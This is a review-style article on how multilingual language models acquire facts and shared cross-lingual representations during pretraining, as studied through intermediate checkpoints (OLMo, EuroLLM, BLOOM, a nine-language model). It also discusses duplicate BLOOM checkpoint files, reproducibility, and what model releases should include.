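For *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues needed a model with both intermediate checkpoints and well-documented training data. Few such models existed, so they used the updated 7B OLMo model from 2024, which was trained mostly on English text with small amounts of other languages. They tested it every 1,000 steps (4.2 billion tokens) up to step 50,000, then every 5,000 steps up to step 400,000, which made 121 checkpoints including the untrained model.

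Each checkpoint was tested on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. English accuracy reached about 80% by 209 billion tokens and then barely improved. Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off before about 8 billion tokens, while French, Spanish and Catalan kept improving. Sharing a script with English seemed to help more than belonging to the same language family, since Turkish kept improving and Greek did not.

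The number of training documents that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", predicted well whether the model knew it. But in each language other than English, the model also correctly recalled 134 to 384 facts that seemed too rare in that language for it to have learned them there. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to transfer from English. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, the model already recalled more than 60% of them correctly by step 20,000, or 84 billion tokens.

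These numbers are weaker evidence for transfer than they appear, for three reasons. Liu and colleagues chose the facts because the model got them right at step 400,000, so accuracy on them was bound to rise at some point. Many of the facts have few possible answers, such as the names of continents, which makes guessing easier. Liu and colleagues also set the threshold for "rare" separately in each language, choosing the value that best predicted the model's answers. In Arabic, the threshold was 3,485 documents, so the model could have learned many of the "rare" facts directly from Arabic text.

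They also found that the model represented these facts more like their English versions than it did the rare facts it got wrong. But a clear difference appeared only after about 209 billion tokens, when accuracy in Arabic, Greek and Korean had already stopped rising quickly, so the similarity is unlikely to explain the early gains.

The many checkpoints make this the most detailed record of how a 7B model learns facts in several languages. It is less useful for showing when meaning becomes shared across languages in a multilingual model, because OLMo's training data contained only small, uncontrolled amounts of languages other than English.

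### Moving a concept from one set of languages to another

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner and colleagues used activation patching on 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM 1.7B to test whether the model uses representations shared across languages. Each prompt contained five translated words and a sixth for the model to translate.

In one example, the model had to translate the French *triomphe* (triumph) into English. The researchers had first run prompts that translated "curtain" between other languages, such as Finnish to Polish and Polish to Spanish. They recorded the model's activations at the last token of the word for "curtain" and averaged them over 42 language pairs, none of which included French or English. They then ran the French prompt and, from the tenth layer upwards, replaced the activations at the last token of *triomphe* with this average.

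If the model now writes "curtain", the averaged activations must have carried the concept in a form the model can turn into English. Averaging separate, language-specific codes would probably not work. The model also has to get the output language from the prompt, since none of the averaged activations came from translations into English.

The researchers repeated this with 256 pairs of concepts and English, Russian and Chinese as output languages. They required the whole word to be right, because "organ" and "organizer" can start with the same token. They compared the results with unpatched translation of the same word and with patching from a prompt that only copied an English word.

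For most language pairs, patching from many languages worked at least as well as ordinary translation at nearly every checkpoint. It also worked about as well as patching from English alone. Körner and colleagues conclude that a shared concept space develops early and that separate concept spaces for each language do not come long before it.

The first conclusion is well supported, though less so at the first two checkpoints, where many of the model's answers were nonsense, because matching ordinary translation means little when both are poor. The second conclusion seems to conflict with Riemenschneider and Frank, who found language-specific neurons first and shared ones later. But they saw the language-specific stage at 5 billion tokens, and EuroLLM's first checkpoint comes at 48 billion. If EuroLLM went through a similar stage, that stage could have ended before the first checkpoint.

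Native speakers also checked the patched answers by hand, which showed that some apparent gains were not better translation. French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model answered "avocado" without patching and "attorney", the expected answer, with it. The answer changed because the other languages in the average have separate words for the two meanings. Patching also led the model to write "tower" instead of copying the French word *tour* into English. Such changes raise accuracy, so patching can beat ordinary translation without giving the model any new knowledge of the language.

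In the last 10% of training, after EuroLLM's data changed, translation improved again, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. Under patching, the share of exact answers rose while the share of synonyms stayed about the same, which suggests that the representations had become more precise. Körner and colleagues suspect that the new parallel text, which linked many languages directly, helped, but the better general text added at the same time could also be the cause.

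### What the first checkpoint leaves out

Körner and colleagues repeated the test for translation into English with two other models, whose series start at very different points:

| Model | First checkpoint | Patching from many languages |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | About 1 billion tokens | Improves during training |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | About 48 billion tokens | Matches ordinary translation early, then improves |
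| Apertus 8B | 210 billion tokens | Already works at the first checkpoint and improves little |

Apertus had also learned most of the ordinary translations by its first checkpoint, so its series starts too late to show when sharing began.

The first OLMo 2 checkpoint comes earlier than Ai2's regular 1,000-step schedule would produce, so Ai2 seems to have published at least one extra checkpoint. OLMo 2 would be the best of the three models for studying early training, but Ai2 trained it on English text. In OLMo 2, patching from English worked better than patching from many languages, particularly early in training, and the gap was larger than in the other two models. Körner and colleagues suggest that sharing develops later in OLMo 2 because its training data includes other languages only by chance.

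None of the three models combines deliberate multilingual training with early checkpoints. Some of the same researchers therefore trained one that did.

### A checkpoint every 185 million tokens

Körner and colleagues trained a nine-language model for *Copy First, Translate Later*. English made up half of the training text, and German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Indonesian, Chinese and Japanese made up 6.25% each. The last of the model's 200 checkpoints, at 37 billion tokens, comes earlier in training than EuroLLM's first.

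They added no parallel text on purpose, but some appeared by chance, as it does in most web data. Between 0.24% and 1.61% of sentences, depending on the language pair, had an apparent translation in the same stretch of training data. This share stayed stable throughout the run, so a sudden increase in translated text is unlikely to explain any change in the model.

In the main test, the model again translated single words after seeing five examples. The test covered 100 concepts in 72 language directions, or 7,200 word pairs. In 77% of the pairs, the two words share no tokens, so the model cannot get the answer by copying. In 4.4%, copying gives a correct answer, as with *ala*, which means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian. In the remaining pairs, the words share some tokens.

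The model learned basic grammar and copying first. By 9.5 billion tokens, it repeated a word on request 94% of the time and chose the grammatical sentence in more than 90% of test pairs in each of six European languages. It also copied when it should have translated. At first, it often repeated one of the answers in the examples, an error that peaked at 6.7 billion tokens. From about 7.5 billion, it more often repeated the word it was asked to translate. Between 7 and 15 billion tokens, copying was the most common error and accounted for up to 56% of all answers.

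Partial copying caused subtler mistakes. When asked to translate the German *irrtümlich* (mistaken) into French, the model copied the opening "irr" and completed it as *irréparable* (irreparable).

At about 11 billion tokens, the model began to translate words that share no tokens with their translations, and copying errors started to decline. Körner and colleagues divide training here into a copying phase and a translation phase. The learning rate does not explain the change, since it rose over roughly the first 3.7 billion tokens and began to fall only in the last 10% of training.

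The researchers used the logit lens to follow the competition between copying and translating through the layers. At each layer L, they calculated

margin = log p(translation) − log p(copied word)

where p is the probability the model would give each word if it stopped at that layer. A rise from one layer to the next favours translation, and a fall favours copying. A few layers favoured copying from the first phase onwards and continued to do so. In the second phase, translation gained ground in most of the other layers, until it more often won at the end.

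They also identified weights in the first three layers that control whether the model copies. Halving these weights in the final model reduced copied answers from 2,203 to 964, with only a small loss in translation accuracy. Doubling them nearly tripled copying.

### Dating a mechanism before it affects the answers

The model's answers show when it can translate, but the mechanism it needs might form earlier and go unused. To test this, Körner and colleagues divided the model's 24 layers into three blocks. Based on earlier research, they assumed that the bottom block converts words into shared meanings, the middle block processes those meanings, and the top block turns them into words in the output language.

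They then combined the bottom and top blocks of the finished model with the middle block of an earlier checkpoint, without further training. If such a hybrid translates well, the middle block must already have been able to perform its role in translation at that checkpoint.

Hybrids began to outperform the original checkpoints after about 10 billion tokens. A hybrid with the middle block from the checkpoint at 18.8 billion tokens reached 90% of the final model's accuracy, and one with the block from 25 billion tokens reached 98%. The original checkpoints at those token counts were less accurate, so the middle layers had developed before the rest of the model could make full use of them.

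Layer swapping is less specific evidence for shared meaning than activation patching. Hybrids with the final bottom and middle blocks and an earlier top block did about as well during the first half of training. The top layers therefore seem to have matured at about the same time, and the bottom layers may have limited the model's performance. The method also doesn't directly test whether two languages use the same activations. The result at 18.8 billion tokens is good evidence that the upper two-thirds of the model were nearly ready, but weaker evidence that a shared concept space was.

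### Comparing the dates

The four multilingual models with usable results give different limits for when sharing developed:

| Model | Last point without clear sharing | First point with it |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 560M | 5 billion tokens | 52 billion tokens |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | Not observed | 48 billion tokens or soon after |
| Apertus 8B | Not observed | 210 billion tokens |
| Nine-language 1.7B model | About 10 billion tokens | 11 to 19 billion tokens |

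These limits are compatible, but they come from different tests. The amount of training text in each language may also be a better basis for comparing models than total tokens. The nine-language model had been trained on about 0.7 billion tokens in each language other than English when translation began, and 1.2 billion when the middle layers were nearly ready.

If those amounts applied elsewhere, French, at about 6% of EuroLLM's data, would reach the same stage between about 11 and 20 billion tokens into training. Estonian, at about 1%, would reach it between about 70 and 120 billion, after EuroLLM's first checkpoint. In SmolLM3, an average non-English language would reach it between about 45 and 80 billion tokens, before its first checkpoint at 94 billion.

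If the amount of text per language matters more, an average non-English language in Prelude, at about 0.6% of the data, would join the shared space between about 120 and 205 billion total tokens, a period with five scheduled checkpoints. If total tokens matter more, the change would come before Prelude's first checkpoint, at 20 billion. Comparing a common language with a rare one in Prelude could help decide between the two explanations, because the rare language should join much later if the amount of text per language matters.

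In the nine-language model, word frequency did not predict well when the model first translated a word correctly. Counts of the original word, its translation and the two together explained only 8.7% of the variation.

### How far one small run can be trusted

The nine-language model was still improving when training stopped, and it translated only 32% of the test words correctly. EuroLLM 1.7B, which is about the same size but had over 100 times as much training text, scored 61% on the same test. "Largely formed" at 18.8 billion tokens therefore means close to the nine-language model's final level, which was weak. The mechanism might have developed much further with more training.

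The boundary at 11 billion tokens also depends partly on the test. Körner and colleagues say that other words or training data could move it. Copying was never a correct answer in the five examples in a prompt, which might have discouraged it. The list of accepted translations is incomplete, so some correct answers may have counted as errors.

Individual answers are noisy even with dense checkpoints. The model translated 58% of the word pairs correctly at some checkpoint, but got many of them wrong again by the end. With 200 checkpoints, the model has many chances to translate a word correctly by luck, so the first correct translation is weak evidence of when it learned the word. The average over thousands of words is more reliable.

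The timing also comes from only one training run, so it might change with a different random start, more languages or less English. A second run with the same data would show whether the 11-billion-token boundary is stable. A third run with each non-English share halved would test whether the timing depends on the amount of text per language.

The order of events is more convincing than the exact dates. EuroLLM also copied words reliably by its second checkpoint and tended to copy when it should have translated. Since it had different data and far more training, the tendency to copy first is unlikely to be specific to one run. However, the two studies share an author and use a similar test, so a study of whole sentences by an independent team would provide stronger support.

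### Training a model to get the checkpoints

Three of the seven teams trained their own models. The cost depended mostly on how capable the model had to be:

| Model | Hardware | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R copy, 270M | 64 V100 GPUs (no duration stated) | 39 |
| 16-language model, 257M | One A100 GPU for 72 hours | About 44 |
| Nine-language model, 1.7B | Eight A100 GPUs for 281 hours | 200 |

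At $2 per GPU-hour, the 16-language model would cost less than $150 to train and the nine-language model about $4,500. Many university groups could afford either, though these estimates exclude failed runs and the time to prepare the data and write the software.

A team that trains its own model also has information that public series often lack. Körner and colleagues kept the optimizer's state and the batch of text that followed each checkpoint. This let them find the weights that control copying with ExPLAIND, a method that divides each change in the loss among the weights and training examples that caused it. They could not have done the same analysis with published weights alone.

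The main disadvantage of training a new model is that it may differ from the one the researchers set out to understand. Blevins and colleagues had less computing power than XLM-R's developers, so they used batches an eighth as large. Their copy was about 2.4 percentage points worse than the original at identifying parts of speech within a language, though about as good at transfer between languages. They could check this because the finished XLM-R was public. The 16-language model has no such original to be compared with, and only about half of its 257 million parameters are left for anything besides representing its vocabulary.

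All three teams released their models with the intermediate checkpoints, so other researchers can test these findings without paying for the training again.

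## What scarce checkpoints do to the reproducibility of interpretability research

A shortage of checkpoints makes it harder for researchers to check a published finding about training in any of three ways. They can rerun the analysis, which requires the original code and the same checkpoints. They can repeat it on another model, which requires checkpoints from comparable points in that model's training. Or they can train the original model again to see whether the same thing happens, which requires the data, the training code and a lot of computing.

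### Rerunning an analysis on BLOOM

Some BLOOM checkpoint files have the wrong labels, which complicates what should be the easiest check, rerunning an analysis. In September 2026, Holmström and colleagues reported that 10 of the 40 intermediate checkpoints of the five smaller BLOOM models form five pairs of byte-identical files. A model's weights change as it trains, so at least one label in each pair must be wrong. They could not tell which, so they dropped all 10 files.

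| Model | Steps with identical files | Tokens seen, by label | Usable checkpoints | Gaps this leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560M | 10,000 and 500,000 | 5B and 262B | 6 | 0.5B to 52B, 210B to 315B |
| 1.1B | None | | 8 | None |
| 1.7B | 1,000 and 10,000; 250,000 and 300,000 | 1B and 10B; 262B and 315B | 4 | Start to 52B, 210B to the end |
| 3B | 200,000 and 250,000 | 210B and 262B | 6 | 157B to 315B |
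| 7.1B | 100,000 and 200,000 | 105B and 210B | 6 | 52B to 157B, 157B to 262B |

One of Holmström's measures, λ, is the share of tokens whose activations fit another language's typical pattern better than their own. In the 1.1B model, λ jumped somewhere between 5 and 52 billion tokens. In the 3B and 7.1B models, it was already high in the middle layers at the first checkpoint, after about 1 billion tokens. The 1.7B model could have shown whether the jump comes earlier as models grow, but its early checkpoint files were lost, and λ is already high at the first usable one, at 52 billion tokens.

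A duplicate can still help date a change if one of its two labels is right. If λ is high in the 1.7B file labelled both 1,000 and 10,000, the jump came within the first 10 billion tokens, whichever label is correct. If λ is low, the jump came after 1 billion tokens, which hardly narrows the range.

The checkpoint's loss on ordinary text may also show which label is right. Loss falls quickly at first and slowly later, so a 560M model at 5 billion tokens should be easy to tell from one at 262 billion. The 3B pair would be much harder to tell apart, because a model improves little between 210 and 262 billion tokens.

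### Whether the duplicates affected earlier studies

Users had noticed problems with these files years earlier. Around May 2023, TingchenFu opened a thread in BigScience's *bloom-560m-intermediate* suggesting that something was wrong with steps 500,000 and 600,000. ErikaaWang later reported three pairs of identical files in the thread *Please, check the intermediate models you uploaded seriously!!!*, after finding that both files in each pair gave the same output for the same input. As of March 2025, that thread showed no reply.

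Wang and colleagues have their code in a repository under the same username. They listed the three pairs in a footnote to their 2024 paper and removed all six files. They did not study the 3B and 7.1B models, where Holmström and colleagues later found the other two pairs.

Riemenschneider and Frank used one of the duplicates, the 560M file for step 10,000, and their evidence for a language-specific stage comes from that file.

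The clumsy Spanish it produced suggested that the early label was correct, and another of their experiments supports this. They trained a probe to identify a text's language from a single activation. At steps 1,000 and 10,000, the probe did well in every layer. From step 100,000 it did worse on average, especially in the first layer, where accuracy was only 57% at step 400,000. A file from step 500,000 should resemble the later checkpoints, but this one resembles step 1,000. Their finding therefore probably stands, though anyone who reruns the analysis should know that the file has a duplicate.

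It is harder to tell whether the duplicates affected Zeng and colleagues' results, because their text does not list which checkpoints of the 7.1B model they used. If they included steps 100,000 and 200,000, both would have produced identical scores. Their main conclusion, that alignment between languages grows during training, would probably still hold, because the model's first and last checkpoints are not duplicates.

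Comparing checkpoint files byte by byte reveals duplicate uploads, but not damaged or mislabeled files. Holmström and colleagues kept step 600,000 of the 560M model and step 400,000 of the 1.1B model, the two points where Wang and colleagues' measure of shared neurons fell almost to zero. Faulty files could explain the drops, but Wang and colleagues noted that Blevins and colleagues had seen a similar drop in their copy of XLM-R, so the drops could also be real.

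A training log could help settle this. If the log shows a normal loss at step 600,000 but the published file has a high one, the file is wrong. BigScience directed readers to such logs for the 176B model while it was still training.

### Fixed versions and file hashes

Even a correctly labelled checkpoint can change after publication. On Hugging Face, a developer can move a branch name to new files, but each commit has an identifier that always refers to the same version. A user can load that exact version by specifying the identifier instead of the branch name.

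The main branch of BigScience's *bloom-560m-intermediate* has 12 commits from five contributors. One commit corrected the architecture settings, and another added a second copy of the weights in a newer file format. If a paper gives only the repository's name, readers have to guess which version it used. Adding the commit identifier, "fac2c0b" for the latest version, would tell them.

A file hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common type, produces 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. BigScience could have found all five pairs before the release by comparing 40 hashes, without running a model.

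The same weights have different hashes in different file formats, so the developer needs to publish a hash for each format. Users also cannot tell from a hash whether a file comes from the training step on its label. The developer could publish the loss each checkpoint should give on a short public text, so that users could check this in minutes.

Some checkpoints have lacked a clear label. In *Training steps*, malteos had to ask which step an intermediate BLOOM checkpoint came from. The estimate in the discussion was about step 155,000, or 36% of the roughly 430,000 steps needed to go through the training sample. BigScience stopped training the 7.1B model at step 337,500, so if the checkpoint is from that model, it was saved 46% of the way through the actual run. A label with the step number and the tokens seen would have avoided the confusion.

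### Checkpoints available only on request

Körner and colleagues published the code for *When Meanings Meet*, and anyone can run it on the finished EuroLLM model. To reproduce the curves over training, other researchers would have to ask a EuroLLM developer for the intermediate checkpoints.

When checkpoints are available only on request, reproducing a result depends on whether someone still has the files, answers the request and is allowed to share them. A second group also cannot be sure of getting the same versions. Published hashes would solve only the version problem.

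The same researchers' tests on the public Apertus and OLMo 2 checkpoints are relevant to the general conclusion but not to the EuroLLM results, such as the improvement after the training data changed. Storage is unlikely to prevent the release of the EuroLLM checkpoints, since 26 sets of 16-bit weights for a 1.7B model take about 90 GB. If the developers prefer not to release them, the researchers could publish the model's answers at each checkpoint so that others could at least check the scoring.

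### Repeating a finding on another model

A finding from one model family may depend on that family's tokenizer, data mix or architecture. Many families have public final weights, so researchers can often test a claim about finished models on other families. They can test claims about training on far fewer, because most families don't publish intermediate checkpoints.

When Zeng and colleagues repeated their BLOOM analysis on three sizes of Llama 2, they could not test whether alignment between languages grew during training as it had in BLOOM, because Meta had not released the intermediate checkpoints. They did find that Llama 2, which Meta trained on only about 10% non-English data, also responded similarly to sentences with the same meaning in different languages, though less clearly than BLOOM. The first and last layers were both strongly language-specific in BLOOM, but in Llama 2 this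 was true mainly of the last.

Holmström's study shows how a result from one model family can fail to generalize. During pretraining, every BLOOM model reached a high λ except the smallest, BLOOM 560M. A researcher who studied only BLOOM might conclude that a model needs about a billion parameters to share representations across languages. But Qwen3 0.6B, which is about the same size as BLOOM 560M, has a λ of 0.92. Even BLOOM 560M rises from 0.21 to 0.84 after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The threshold is therefore specific to BLOOM's pretraining and does not apply to small models in general.

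The measure itself can also depend on the family. The finished models give these results, where "transfer" is the average score in other languages after fine-tuning on English and ILO is another measure of sharing, based on how often a token's nearest neighbours belong to other languages:

| Model | λ | ILO | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 7.1B | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| XGLM 4.5B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
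| OPT 6.7B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 |

The multilingual XGLM has a λ similar to that of OPT, which was trained mostly on English, but it is much closer to BLOOM in ILO and transfer. Before computing λ, the method keeps only the directions that account for 98% of the variation in the activations. At the layer where λ peaks, this leaves two directions in Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, but about 1,700 in XGLM 4.5B. In models with a high λ, the discarded directions still predicted the language with 96% to 99% accuracy. A high λ therefore partly reflects the shape of the activations, and the jump in BLOOM that was dated using λ needs confirmation from another measure.

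Holmström and colleagues could follow the training of two model families, BLOOM and SmolLM3. In both, sharing is concentrated in a few directions, except in the smallest BLOOM. They had no intermediate checkpoints of XGLM, where sharing is spread over many directions. Without them, outsiders cannot learn whether sharing in XGLM formed gradually or suddenly, or whether it formed at a similar time as in the other two families.

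Testing more sizes of the same family adds less evidence than the number of models suggests. Suppose a study has n models in families of m, and the results within a family have a correlation of r. They are then worth roughly

n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent models. Holmström's 21 models come from five families, so m averages 4.2. With r = 0.5, they would be worth about eight independent models, and with r = 1, five. Holmström and colleagues themselves put the effective number closer to five when comparing families. They checked whether each measure still predicted transfer when they compared models only within families. ILO passed (p = 0.014), but λ and two other measures did not.

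### Tests across sizes, architectures and languages

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Curt Tigges and colleagues tested training-time findings more broadly by following several mechanisms through 300 billion tokens of training in English Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The mechanisms appeared at similar token counts across sizes. This is good evidence that the timing depends little on size within that range, but all the models learned from the same data in the same order, so it doesn't show that the timing would hold for other data.

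James Michaelov and colleagues varied more conditions in their 2025 paper *Language Model Behavioral Phases Are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, covering transformers, two recurrent designs (Mamba and RWKV), and two training datasets. Three factors explained up to 98% of the variation in how the models predicted words: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how closely its meaning fits the context. The models went through similar phases, relying on longer and longer word sequences as training continued.

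That result concerns behaviour in English. Two models can make the same predictions with different internal mechanisms, so the result doesn't show that a particular attention head or shared concept space forms at the same time in each. A comparable multilingual test would need several families of multilingual models with early checkpoints, and these don't yet exist.

Controlled sets of small models can partly make up for the scarcity of checkpoints. For *Beetle*, Salhan, Arnett and colleagues (2026) trained 285 bilingual and 45 monolingual models with about 30 checkpoints each, for a total of roughly 9,900. The bilingual models combine English with one of 21 other languages, and five schedules determine when the English text appears. Because the architecture stays the same, researchers can isolate the effect of the language or the schedule.

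When English was added partway through training, the model's loss on its first language rose abruptly and then partly recovered. The disruption was larger for Chinese and Hindi than for Dutch and German, so a study of Dutch and English alone would have underestimated it. Salhan and colleagues also saved checkpoints more often near the start of each new phase, when they expected the models to change fastest.

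Beetle can supplement a comparison of different model families but can't replace it, because all its models have 125 million parameters and the same design, and none was trained on more than 24 billion tokens. Researchers can use Beetle to test whether a change depends on the language pair, then look for the same change in BLOOM or Prelude.

### Repeating the training run

A training run starts from random weights and usually reads the data in random order. The random seed, a number given to the software, determines both. A second run with another seed shows whether a finding holds for other models trained the same way or only for the first one.

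Thibault Sellam and colleagues at Google built the MultiBERTs for this purpose in 2021. They trained 25 copies of BERT, an English model that fills in hidden words, and published 140 intermediate checkpoints from five of the runs. In 2025, Oskar van der Wal and colleagues did the same for Pythia with the PolyPythias, which add nine runs with new random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The 45 new runs have about 7,000 checkpoints.

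Van der Wal and colleagues found that training mostly followed the same course in every run, apart from a few outliers. Baherwani and colleagues found that individual abilities appear at different times in different Pythia runs. These results are compatible because an average over many tasks or words can rise smoothly in every run even if each run learns skills in a different order.

How many runs a study needs depends on the claim. If a mechanism forms in a share p of all runs, the chance that it appears in every one of n runs is pⁿ. Seeing it in all n therefore makes any value of p below

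0.05^(1/n)

unlikely, because the chance of that result would be less than 5%. With one run, this limit is only 5%. With three it is 37%, with ten 74%, and with 25 it is 89%. A mechanism found in one model might therefore be missing from most others trained in the same way.

### How variation between runs compares with checkpoint spacing

The spread in timing depends on the mechanism. It seems to be small for basic attention heads. For the abilities that Baherwani and colleagues studied, it has no upper limit in the smallest models, because those abilities never appear in some runs.

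Widely spaced checkpoints can hide this variation. The chance that a checkpoint falls between the dates in two runs follows the same rule as for a gradual change within one run: it is the difference between the dates divided by the checkpoint spacing, up to 100%. For a difference of 5 billion tokens:

| Spacing | Example | Chance of seeing a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1B | Pythia | 100% |
| 20.1B | Prelude | 25% |
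| 94.4B | SmolLM3 | 5% |
| 210B | Apertus 8B, if its first interval is typical | 2% |

SmolLM3's checkpoints are 94 billion tokens apart, so two runs with that spacing would usually seem to agree on when a mechanism formed, even if it formed 5 billion tokens later in one than in the other. Their agreement would support the claim that the mechanism forms within a particular 94-billion-token interval, but not a more precise estimate.

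BLOOM, Apertus, SmolLM3 and Prelude each have one published run per size, so nobody can measure this spread in a large multilingual model. Repeating Prelude in full would take about 1.5 million GPU-hours on a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, or $3 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Small models are a realistic alternative. Training Riemenschneider and Frank's 16-language model with ten seeds, for example, would cost less than $1,500 and show how much the timing varies at that size, though larger models could vary by a different amount.

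### Replaying a short part of a run

Sometimes researchers don't need a new run, only more checkpoints from part of an old one. If the developer has published a training state from just before that part, they can replay it:

1. Load the full training state, not just the weights.
2. Feed in the original batches in the original order.
3. Save the weights every few steps, or run the interpretability test during training and save only the results.
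4. Compare the model at the end with the next published checkpoint.

One interval between Prelude's checkpoints is 2,400 steps. Saving the weights every 100 steps over that interval would produce 24 checkpoints about 0.84 billion tokens apart.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, three times as many as running the model. With the same GPU speed and price as above, replaying some of the gaps in public series would cost:

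| Part of the run | Tokens | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, one regular interval | 2.1B | 49 | $100 |
| BLOOM 560M, from 5B to 52B tokens | 47B | 440 | $880 |
| Prelude 9B, one interval | 20.1B | 3,050 | $6,100 |
| SmolLM3 3B, one interval | 94.4B | 4,700 | $9,400 |
| Apertus 8B, before the first checkpoint | 210B | 28,000 | $56,000 |

These figures are probably low, because the nine-language model took about twice as many GPU-hours as the same calculation gives. Many groups could still replay one interval of a small model, but replaying the start of Apertus would need a large grant. The bigger obstacle is that few developers have published the necessary training states.

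The clearest examples come from developers working with their own models. Ai2 repeated the start of its 1B OLMo 2 run to save more checkpoints. EleutherAI and Oba et al. restarted runs partway through to test a change in the data. The training states that Ai2 has promised for Olmicro would let outsiders do the same.

A published training state does not always let users replay or resume training. The first state BigScience uploaded for the 176B BLOOM came from the end of the run, so users could continue training but not replay earlier steps. A user in Hugging Face's *Problem with bloom-1b7 finetuning* could not get training to start with the 1.7B model, even after telling the software to ignore the optimizer's state. The settings specified a model split into four parts, but the repository contained only one.

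### Where an exact replay breaks down

Even with the complete training state, the new weights may not match the old ones exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number that can be represented after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 therefore rounds back to 256, and so does adding another 1. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258.

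Training programs usually add long lists of numbers in a more precise format, which reduces rounding errors but doesn't remove them. The order of addition can change with the number of GPUs, the type of chip or the software version. Some GPU operations also add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Developers can choose deterministic versions that always use the same order, but these often run more slowly. Users would still need the same hardware and software to get identical weights.

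After the first rounding difference, every later step starts from slightly different weights, and the replay can drift away from the original run. For most research, a small drift is acceptable. A researcher can check its size by measuring the mechanism at the end of the replay and in the next published checkpoint. If the two scores agree to within the noise of the test, the new checkpoints are reasonable substitutes for the missing ones. If they don't, the replay shows only what a similar run could have done. Replaying a sudden change needs extra care, because even a small drift could change the step at which it occurs.

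A researcher who knows the data order but lacks the optimizer's state could try to approximate that state by loading the weights, running the batches that came just before the checkpoint, and computing the optimizer's running averages without changing the weights. With OLMo's settings, 100 batches would fill both averages almost completely. The result would be inexact because the original gradients came from slightly earlier weights. Comparing the end of the replay with the next checkpoint would show whether the approximation was good enough.

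### What a release should contain

For others to rerun, extend and repeat work on a model's training, its developer should publish:

- The weights of every checkpoint, including the untrained model, labelled with the step, tokens seen, training stage and learning rate.
- A hash for every file, a commit identifier for every checkpoint, and the loss that each checkpoint should give on a short public text.
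- A list of known faults, with the old files still available after any correction.
- Full training states from early in the run and from just before each change in the data or learning-rate schedule.
- The tokenized data in the order the model saw it, as Salhan and colleagues have released for Beetle, or code that reconstructs it exactly.
- The training code, software versions, hardware layout and complete training log.
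- At least two more runs of a small version of the model with different seeds.
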